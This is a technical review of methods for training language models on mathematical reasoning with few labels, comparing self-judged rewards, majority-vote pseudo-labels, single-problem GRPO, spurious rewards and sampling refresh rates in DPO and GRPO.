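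Judging individual steps does not clearly remove the length bias. In the 72B model of Zhang and colleagues, the average solution to a MATH problem went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length. Multiplying these averages gives a total length of about 513 before and 535 after, so the solutions hardly grew, but the steps that the judge compared became about 59% longer. Zhang and colleagues interpret the longer steps as better ones, though they accept that the judge's preferences played a part.

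Grading also becomes less informative as the answers grow alike. Suppose the answers to a problem differ in quality with standard deviation $q$, and the judge's errors are independent with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed, the share of a score gap that reflects a real difference in quality is, on average,

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+e^2}$$

When the variance in answer quality, $q$, equals the variance in the judge's errors, $e$, half the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers reflects a real difference in quality. If training halves the differences in quality and the judge's errors stay the same size, only a fifth of the gap is real, and the model mostly learns the judge's errors from the pairs. A five-point scale makes this worse because good answers cluster near the top. The Meta-Rewarding experiments needed eleven gradings per reply to break ties.

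These errors don't always overwhelm the useful signal within a few rounds. The judge in the original self-rewarding loop improved on chat, and the step judge held steady. But the first judge started with human rankings, and the second with judgements from o1 and a model trained on human labels. Neither experiment ran for more than three rounds of DPO.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical argument that repeated self-rewarding is reliable. The reward in their analysis isn't a rubric grade. It is $\log\pi_t(y|x)$, the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer. With this reward, the exact solution to the training objective becomes

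$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round therefore raises the probability of the answers that were already more likely. If two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\beta=1$, the probability of the first rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds, whether or not that answer is correct.

Their main theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. For a chosen $\delta$, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

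$$\varepsilon\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answer pairs per round and $T$ the number of rounds. $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability the initial model gives its most probable answer, so it is large when that model is uncertain. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most probable answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable answer and the second most probable. $B$ shrinks exponentially with $T$. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor initial model and protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

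The theorem doesn't support the claim about bias, because it doesn't involve correctness. A model that replied "0" to every prompt with complete certainty would satisfy the bound.

Iteration also helps less than the formula suggests. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the initial model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so $B$ is never larger than $A$, even after one round. Further rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor initial model still affects the bound through $c$. The analysis also assumes that all answers have the same length, so it cannot capture the length bias seen in practice.

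### Votes turned into preference pairs

Majority voting scores an answer by counting how many of the model's sampled answers agree with it, instead of asking a judge. It assumes that independent mistakes rarely agree, because a problem has many possible wrong answers and only one correct one. Prasad and colleagues tested it with DPO on the base version of Llama-3 8B, sampling eight answers per problem. They used a problem only if the leading answer won at least half the votes, and raised this threshold in the second round. Their loss includes the NLL term, so the main difference from Iterative RPO is the source of the scores.

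| Source of scores | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.0 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Reference answers | 61.4 | 64.3 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Reference answers, plus votes on generated problems | 63.6 | 66.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

(Figures are accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH.)

After two rounds, training with voting came within a point of training with reference answers. The first GSM8K round is the cleanest comparison, because neither method used generated problems, and the gap there was 0.4 points. In the other rounds, the voting runs had extra problems written by a model, while the runs that used only reference answers had none. Both methods also relied on labels outside the training loop, because Prasad and colleagues held out about 800 labelled problems from each dataset to choose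 the best checkpoint and the voting threshold, which is more than a project starting from 500 seed problems would have.

The threshold trades the quality of pairs against their number. The figures below are for one round on MATH. The accuracy margin is how much more often the chosen answers were correct than the rejected ones.

| Minimum vote share | Training pairs | Accuracy margin (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
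|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.8 |

The strictest threshold gave the most accurately labelled pairs but the worst model, most likely because the 700 pairs it kept were too few. Strict filtering is especially harmful when data are scarce, because removing wrong votes also removes the hard problems, where the model's answers disagree most.

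Training on votes also makes later votes less useful. As the model became more consistent, Prasad and colleagues struggled to find answers to reject and had to sample eight more answers at a higher temperature. A third round of training brought little further gain.

### Votes as rewards in reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses votes as the reward for GRPO. The model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. For each question, it writes 64 answers, the most common one serves as the label, and the update uses 32 of them.

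On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels, and the learning curve with votes came close to the curve with true answers. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so this comparison isolates the effect of the scorer, as Prasad and colleagues' experiment does for DPO.

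The trained models also beat the majority vote of the models they started from. This is possible even though the method learns only from votes, because the votes come from the current model and improve as it does, and because what the model learns on one problem can help with another.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those in the middle level, whereas a model limited by difficulty would do best on the easiest. After training on the easiest level alone, it solved 71.2% of those problems, and its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 units of length. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. The model may largely have learned to finish its answers cleanly, which even a rough reward can teach.

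### One vote that helps and one that harms

Suppose a problem asks how many bottles are in 17 crates of 24, and the model's eight answers are 408, 408, 408, 398, 418, 308, 428 and 406. The correct answer, 408, has only three votes, but it wins the vote because the wrong answers all differ. GRPO then gives the three correct answers an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, the same values it would give if the answers were scored against the reference answer.

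Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides out at 30 km/h and returns by the same route at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40, but averaging the two speeds gives 45. If the model answers 45 five times, 40 twice and 50 once, the vote rewards the wrong answer, giving each 45 an advantage of +0.77 and each 40 an advantage of −1.29. With the reference answer, each 40 would get +1.73. Prasad and colleagues' method would also choose a 45, and its five votes out of eight would pass their threshold.

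Repeated training widens the difference. In the exact solution to the training objective with $\beta=1$, the odds of the rewarded answer grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. If the sampled shares match the model's true probabilities, the probability of the correct answer 408 rises from 37.5% to 62% after one round and 82% after two. The wrong answer 45 rises from 62.5% to 82% and then 92%, while the correct answer 40 falls from 25% to 12% and then 5%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows.

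Taking more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from sampling error, where the vote picks something other than the model's most likely answer. For a question with two possible answers, sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the other error doesn't shrink. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of 5 samples is correct about 68% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are correct about 32% and 5% of the time, so the larger vote is worse.

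Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong votes do less damage than their frequency suggests. Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote found the correct label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from the wrong label, so they correctly receive 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

However, the overall share of correct rewards is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong and makes up a sixth of the samples, and hardly any samples are correct. About five in six rewards are still right, because the other wrong answers are correctly scored as wrong. But GRPO gives the most common answer an advantage of +2.24 and every other answer, including any correct one, −0.45, so training on that problem reinforces only the wrong answer. Training can still help overall, because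 the other problems have correct labels and what the model learns from them may carry over.

### When training on votes collapses

A model can get a perfect vote reward by giving the same answer every time, whatever the question. Every group of answers is then uniform, so GRPO gets no signal to undo the change. Ground-truth rewards can also leave uniform groups, but they never reward a move towards uniformly wrong answers.

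Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on six benchmarks and recorded the final model's score instead of the best score during training. Three of the 30 runs collapsed. Two of these were on AIME 2025, with models that had solved less than 1% of the problems before training. In some other runs, the model got much worse without collapsing. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Another method, which rewards the model's confidence instead of agreement with its majority vote, collapsed in 11 of 30 runs.

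Wang and colleagues' own method combines votes with online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the current model. It makes smaller updates when the vote is close and stores the answers to problems on which every sample agreed, so that later training doesn't overwrite them. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of the 30 settings but still collapsed on the same two AIME runs. Wang and colleagues note that these measures address only unstable votes. The method can't distinguish a confident majority for a wrong answer from one for a right answer.

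Other repairs that use only the vote have the same limit. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a leading answer as correct only under strict conditions and otherwise focuses on identifying wrong answers. This avoids accepting weak majorities but can't detect an error shared by a strong majority. Tool verification can, because it uses evidence from outside the model. Testing on even a few dozen labelled problems held back from training would reveal a collapse in accuracy, though not a small decline.

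### What each method needs

Voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, such as a number. Prasad and colleagues applied their method to logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table. Identical answers were so rare that the researchers doubled the number of samples to 16 and at first accepted any answer with two votes. Rubric grading can score a proof or a medical explanation, but simple voting can't, because neither has a final answer that a program can extract and compare.

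The correct answer must also be more common than any single wrong one. This is harder when a question has few options, because wrong answers are spread over fewer choices. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model may also lack the knowledge that GPQA requires, so the answer format is only one possible cause.

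Rubric grading allows more freedom in the form of the answer, but it relies more on the model's ability to judge. In all three rubric-grading studies, the model learned to judge partly from examples of good judgement, built from human rankings or from labelled reasoning steps and o1's judgements. In a field where experts are scarce, this may only mean that they have to provide grades instead of answers. Grading also adds to the computation needed to generate answers. The Meta-Rewarding experiments generated seven replies per prompt and then 77 gradings of them, while TTRL generated 64 answers and needed no gradings.

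## Reinforcement learning against reference answers with few problems

Checking against a reference answer avoids the main weakness of self-judged rewards, because a common wrong answer no longer gets a reward. But each reference answer may take an expert's time to write, so it matters how many labelled problems reinforcement learning needs. In some experiments, training on a single problem produced a large gain, although much of that gain did not depend on the label.

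### What the algorithm gets from each label

One reference answer can be used to grade any number of attempts. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a model with GRPO on 100 problems for 300 steps, grading 64 answers at each step. This produced 19,200 graded answers, or 192 per reference answer. Each problem came up about 24 times, and the model had changed between those times, so it gave new answers and training could correct new mistakes.

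The model also learns from wrong answers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the wrong answers together have as much weight in the update as the correct ones. A group provides no training signal only when its answers are all correct or all wrong.

With fewer problems, a project can also sample more answers to each one. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers includes a correct one less than 1% of the time, but 1,024 answers include at least one 64% of the time. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reusing problems up to 25 times did almost as well as training on new ones.

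### How the success rate changes

Under GRPO, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on the problem. Mroueh uses this gap to track the success rate on a single problem from one update to the next. The analysis ignores clipping, keeps the reference model fixed at the starting point, and assumes that each update reaches the exact solution of the training objective. The success rate after update $n$ is then

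$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)}$$

(The full version adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the model starts at $p_0=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, then $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\approx0.433$, and the gap between the normalised rewards for correct and incorrect answers is $1/0.433\approx2.31$. The odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{2.31}\approx10.1$, from 1:3 to about 3.4:1, which is a success rate of 77%. With the same $\beta$, raw rewards of 0 and 1 would give only 48%, because the gap between them is 1.

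The second update raises the rate only from 77% to 78%. The gap at 77% is 2.38, which gives a larger factor, but this factor still multiplies the original odds of 1:3 because the KL penalty is measured from the original model. With further updates, the rate levels off near 81%.

Mroueh proves that any such resting point lies above the starting rate, as long as the starting rate is strictly between 0 and 100%. A problem the model never solves stays at 0%. For some combinations of $\beta$ and starting rate, the sequence never settles.

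Real training is much slower than these exact updates. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the success rate on the same problem from 25% to almost 100% in one update. Mroueh used that value to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one pass over GSM8K, and the average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Of the test problems examined individually, some soon reached 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero barely improved. The formula also treats each problem separately, so it can't predict how much training on one problem helps with another.

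### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight answers to each copy. Their longest runs used about two million answers to that problem, whereas four rounds of Iterative RPO on GSM8K used 120 answers per problem.

| Starting model | Untrained | 1 problem | 2 problems | 4 problems | 1,209 problems |
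|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.6 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

(Figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.)

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209, but Llama gained much less from either set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's long solutions, benefited more from extra problems. Its average score rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 47.9% with 16.

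The problem in the table is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. It was not especially hard, since the untrained 1.5B model usually set it up correctly and went wrong only on the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The label was 12.8, slightly above the correct root of about 12.7.

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Training could continue because an entropy term encouraged varied output, which led to occasional mistakes. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, so even a rare mistake produces a strong update. Late in training, the model's reasoning on this problem turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

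Wang and colleagues needed all 1,209 labels to find the sail problem, because they ranked the problems by how much accuracy on each had varied during an earlier run on the full set. The result therefore doesn't mean that a project could have managed with one label. The choice of problem was not critical, though. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to between 64.0% and 74.4%. The two weakest had a wrong label or were too hard for the model to solve. Wang and colleagues also picked the best checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which uses many more labels and inflates the results. Training on one problem also saved no computation.

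### How much of the gain is formatting

The untrained 1.5B model put an answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on the sail problem with a reward for giving any extractable answer, right or wrong. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 29.2%. Rewarding only answers that matched the reference raised the average to 35.0%, so the format reward alone accounts for two-thirds of the gain.

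Training mostly got the model to finish its solutions. Putting answers in boxes accounted for little of the gain, since the untrained model's score hardly changed when a second model looked for the correct answer anywhere in its responses.

When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt with a solution written by the model, the 7B model's average rose from 22.4% to 37.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 40.2%. The model evidently had the ability already, and one worked example brought most of it out. Consistent with this, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

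Changing the training label from 12.8 to 12.7 lowered the MATH-500 score only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.4%. The score was 57.0% with the wrong answer 4, which the model sometimes gives, and 64.4% with a large number it never gives. An absurd label gives GRPO no learning signal because every response in a group gets the same reward. A plausible wrong label trains the model to make a mistake, as does a majority vote that settles on a common error.

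For the same reason, random labelling errors had a limited effect in larger sets. Replacing 60% of the 1,209 labels with random wrong ones lowered the average only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% replaced, the average was 31.2%, lower than after training on the sail problem alone. An expert's mistakes may be more harmful than random ones, because the model is more likely to make the same ones.

### Which problems to label

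Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend labelling the problems the model most often gets wrong. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K training problem, ranked the problems by success rate, and trained with GRPO on a tenth of the set, about 750 problems. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
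|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Easy problems soon produce groups of answers that all receive the same reward. When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest tenth of problems, only 4% of steps had both correct and wrong answers, compared with 34% on the hardest tenth. Llama started from a lower score, so even its easiest problems produced mixed groups 21% of the time, and the choice of problems mattered less.

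Training on the hardest problems gained only one to five points more than training on a random selection. The advantage was larger on a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, where a tenth of the training pool was 12 problems. Qwen3-4B gained 13.6 points when trained on the hardest 12 and lost 1.6 when trained on a random 12. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on AIME 2025, but the difference was one question out of 15.

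This advice is hard to apply in practice because the researchers measured success rates by checking answers against labels for the whole pool, and selection is meant to avoid the need for all those labels. Disagreement among the model's own answers might serve as a substitute, though their experiments don't test it. Choosing the hardest problems would also be risky on a more difficult set. These models can solve most GSM8K problems, but in a set with many problems they can't solve, those problems would fill the hardest tenth and yield no updates.

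Bauer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three kinds of generated problem, comparing easy problems with an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other models solved it. Test accuracy is in percent.

| Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
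| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting, training on 100 mixed-difficulty problems matched training on 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 5×" sample efficiency. This result is weak evidence for a general rule. Each figure comes from one training run, and the run on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and ended below the untrained model. On spatial problems, 200 easy ones did as well as 100 mixed ones. On graphs, easy problems did better at every size, because the model more often reached the token limit before answering when the graphs were harder. The paper also gives two different results for the model trained on 100 mixed counting problems, 50.0%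 in the text and 44.2% in the table.

Training on more problems sometimes made the result worse. Training ran for a fixed number of steps, so each problem in a larger set was used fewer times. With the 500 mixed counting problems, validation accuracy was still improving when training stopped.

Chaudhry repeated the counting comparison with a related base model, a modified problem generator and three runs per condition. Training on the mixed set raised the score from 67.3% to 78.8%, and training on the easy set raised it to 74.3%. The difference between the two was smaller than the threshold Chaudhry had set before training, and on a harder test set, training on the easy problems gave the higher score. Chaudhry also removed 27 of the 100 mixed problems because the untrained model had solved them in either all or none of eight attempts. Training on the remaining 73 gave a similar score of 77.8%.

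Together, these results support avoiding problems the model always or never solves. Beyond that, a varied selection seems reasonable, but the experiments don't establish a more precise rule for choosing problems.

### More ability or more reliability

If training on one problem can improve a model so much, it may mostly make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ answers is correct. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$.

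Both can be true if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt then rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern when training on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. In contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@$k$ at every $k$, because it brought in reasoning from outside the model being trained.

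One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number without valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of six on the harder AIME 2024. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is unlikely. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose work Bauer and colleagues summarise, counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and concluded that training does expand what a model can do.

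Other replies change how the model is trained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems by difficulty can take a model beyond its starting abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would do so, and their experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Their result therefore describes common training runs of that time and does not set a limit on reinforcement learning.

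In small-data runs, the evidence favours the view that training makes a model more reliable rather than giving it new abilities. Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98.0% of 100 counting problems within 64 attempts, which left almost no room for new abilities to appear, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. On the hardest third of the test set, however, accuracy with one attempt rose from 29% to 58% after training on mixed problems. This finding does not distinguish GRPO from iterative DPO, because Xiong and colleagues also saw trained and untrained models converge after iterative DPO when the number of attempts, $k$, was large.

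### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the reference answers with useless signals and still got large gains. (This Shao is not the lead author of *DeepSeekMath*.) The *Spurious Rewards* results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Reference answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
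| Wrong labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards would otherwise be expected to cancel out, since any answer is as likely to gain probability as to lose it. With a limit of 20%, a token at 90% probability can't rise far enough to reach the upper limit, so the rule limits only its decreases, while a token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. On balance, random updates can therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, and some of Qwen's habits help with mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that added 19.4 points on MATH-500 without any training.

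Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that a Qwen2.5-Math model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown only part of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and that the gains from useless rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on such rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that memorisation can't fully explain the gains. It used training problems that don't appear in Qwen's listed training sources, but Qwen could still have memorised the test problems.

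*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found the effect in OLMo-2 and Llama models as well as Qwen. Early attempts to reproduce it on Llama and OLMo-2 had failed, which suggested that it was peculiar to Qwen. An OLMo-2 checkpoint went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems after training with random rewards. The training prompts contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens, so there was no problem to solve and nothing to memorise. Training on the random tokens alone gave a sharply different result, so the instruction mattered. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

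Rewards that don't measure correctness don't always improve a model. On Chaudhry's counting task, the untrained model scored 67.3%. Training on the same 100 mixed problems raised the score to 78.7% with a correctness reward, but lowered it to 63.7% with a format-only reward and 47.7% with a random one. Each control was run only once, but the 31-point difference between the correctness and random rewards is hard to attribute to chance.

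These findings weaken some of the evidence for majority voting. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes worked nearly as well as training it on reference answers, but so did training it on deliberately wrong labels. A small gap on that model and benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the votes' quality.

The untrained model's score is a poor baseline for any small dataset, because training with a format-only reward can also raise it. A better baseline is the score after the same training with a random or format-only reward, preferably on more than one model family and on problems published after the models were trained. The choice of baseline can considerably change a comparison between the two training loops. Suppose iterative DPO took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 30.2% and reinforcement learning took it to 35.0%. The gains over the untrained model would be 12.6 and 17.4 points,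 which look broadly similar, but the gains over the 29.2% that a format reward achieves would be 1.0 and 5.8 points.

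## How often the model's answers are sampled afresh

Even with the same labels, iterative preference optimisation and reinforcement learning differ in their loss and in their refresh rate, which is how often training switches to the newest model to generate answers. To show which difference matters, an experiment has to vary one and hold the other fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues came close to this in 2025 and found that the refresh rate mattered more than the loss.

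### A dial with two ends

The interval $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. In offline DPO, the starting model generates all the answers, so $s$ is infinite. At $s=1$, every update uses answers from the newest model. "Iterative", "semi-online" and "online" refer to parts of this range.

| Scheme | Updates between refreshes |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no refresh |
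| Iterative RPO on GSM8K | up to 5,000 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 to 100 |
| GRPO in common software | about 4 |
| Fully online DPO or GRPO | 1 |

The GRPO figure of about four comes from *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* by Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), who note that GRPO, by design, is usually run on slightly out-of-date answers. Neither the DPO loss nor the GRPO loss determines how often answers are sampled afresh. The DPO loss works on answers from any source, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives GRPO-type updates without assuming that the answers come from the current model.

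### The mathematics runs

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition and textbook mathematics. A program checked each answer against the label. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500, 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems and AMC23, a small set of competition problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
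| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, refresh every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained about half as much as the other methods. Sampling new answers every 100 updates worked as well as sampling them at every update, and DPO with fresh answers matched GRPO. The held-out NuminaMath set gives the most reliable comparison because its standard errors are only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Those errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

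The offline result may also depend on tuning. All the mathematics runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that offline DPO scored 58.5% on MATH-500 at that rate, 69.4% at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 54.8% at $10^{-5}$. That range of almost 15 points makes a five-point gap seem less reliable.

The refreshed DPO runs also updated the reference model along with the generating model, while the offline run kept it fixed at the starting point. Xiong and colleagues had gained three to four points from updating the reference model alone, so this may explain some of the five-point difference.

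### What kept training stable

Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during online DPO on mathematics because, when they left it fixed, the answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. Early in training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, and this apparently led the model to shorten its answers too much.

DPO runs also diverged without warning. Raising epsilon, a setting in the Adam optimiser, from the $10^{-8}$ used in the chat runs to $10^{-4}$ made the mathematics runs steadier. Adam scales each parameter's step by dividing by a measure of its recent gradients, and epsilon is a small constant added to that divisor. If epsilon is tiny, the steps stay large even when the gradients have almost vanished, and training follows noise.

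Sampling new answers during training did not prevent the loss of variety that limits later rounds of Iterative RPO. The model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated in every mathematics run that did this, with both DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no such concentration, but the measurement used answers from the generating model, which never changes in offline training. Adding a loss term that rewards variety did not reliably solve the problem.

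Two other changes to the loss made little difference, and neither clearly beat plain DPO. One averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer to a problem instead of picking one pair at random. The other added the GRPO loss on top.

### Why online DPO and GRPO finish level

The two methods' updates are nearly the same. DPO weights each pair's update by $\beta/2$ at the start of a round, and the weight falls from there. In the fully online mathematics run, the reference model changed at every update, so the weight stayed at $\beta/2$.

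Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, reach the same result starting from GRPO. If the model samples only two answers to a problem and just one is correct, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. For freshly sampled answers, the GRPO update therefore also pushes the probability of the correct answer up and that of the wrong one down with equal, constant weight.

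The match between DPO and GRPO requires 0/1 rewards, answers from the current model, no KL penalty and no division by answer length (Wu and colleagues keep that division, and Lanchantin and colleagues drop it). Each method also has an effect that the other lacks: DPO's weight shrinks during training when the reference model stays fixed, and GRPO's clipping rule applies when answers come from an earlier version of the model.

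Wu and colleagues then tested whether two answers per problem are enough by training Qwen2.5-Math and a small distilled DeepSeek model for ten passes over about 7,500 problems. With two answers, the models reached 98.1% of the average score they reached with sixteen, using an eighth of the samples and about a fifth of the training time. The 7B Qwen model trained on MATH scored 75.2% on MATH-500 with two answers and 75.9% with sixteen.

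They kept 512 answers in each batch by using 256 problems with two answers each instead of 32 problems with sixteen, and raised the learning rate eightfold. A project with only 100 labelled problems can't fill a batch with 256 different problems. If it repeats problems within the batch, it is already generating more than two answers for some of them, and might as well compare all the answers to each problem with each other.

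Small groups also waste more of the hard and easy problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ answers provides no signal as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, 82% of groups of two and 19% of groups of sixteen provide no signal. Wu and colleagues argue that many small groups find a correct answer at least as often as one large group, as long as the model is improving. But their proof assumes the same total number of samples, while the small groups in their main experiment used an eighth as many.

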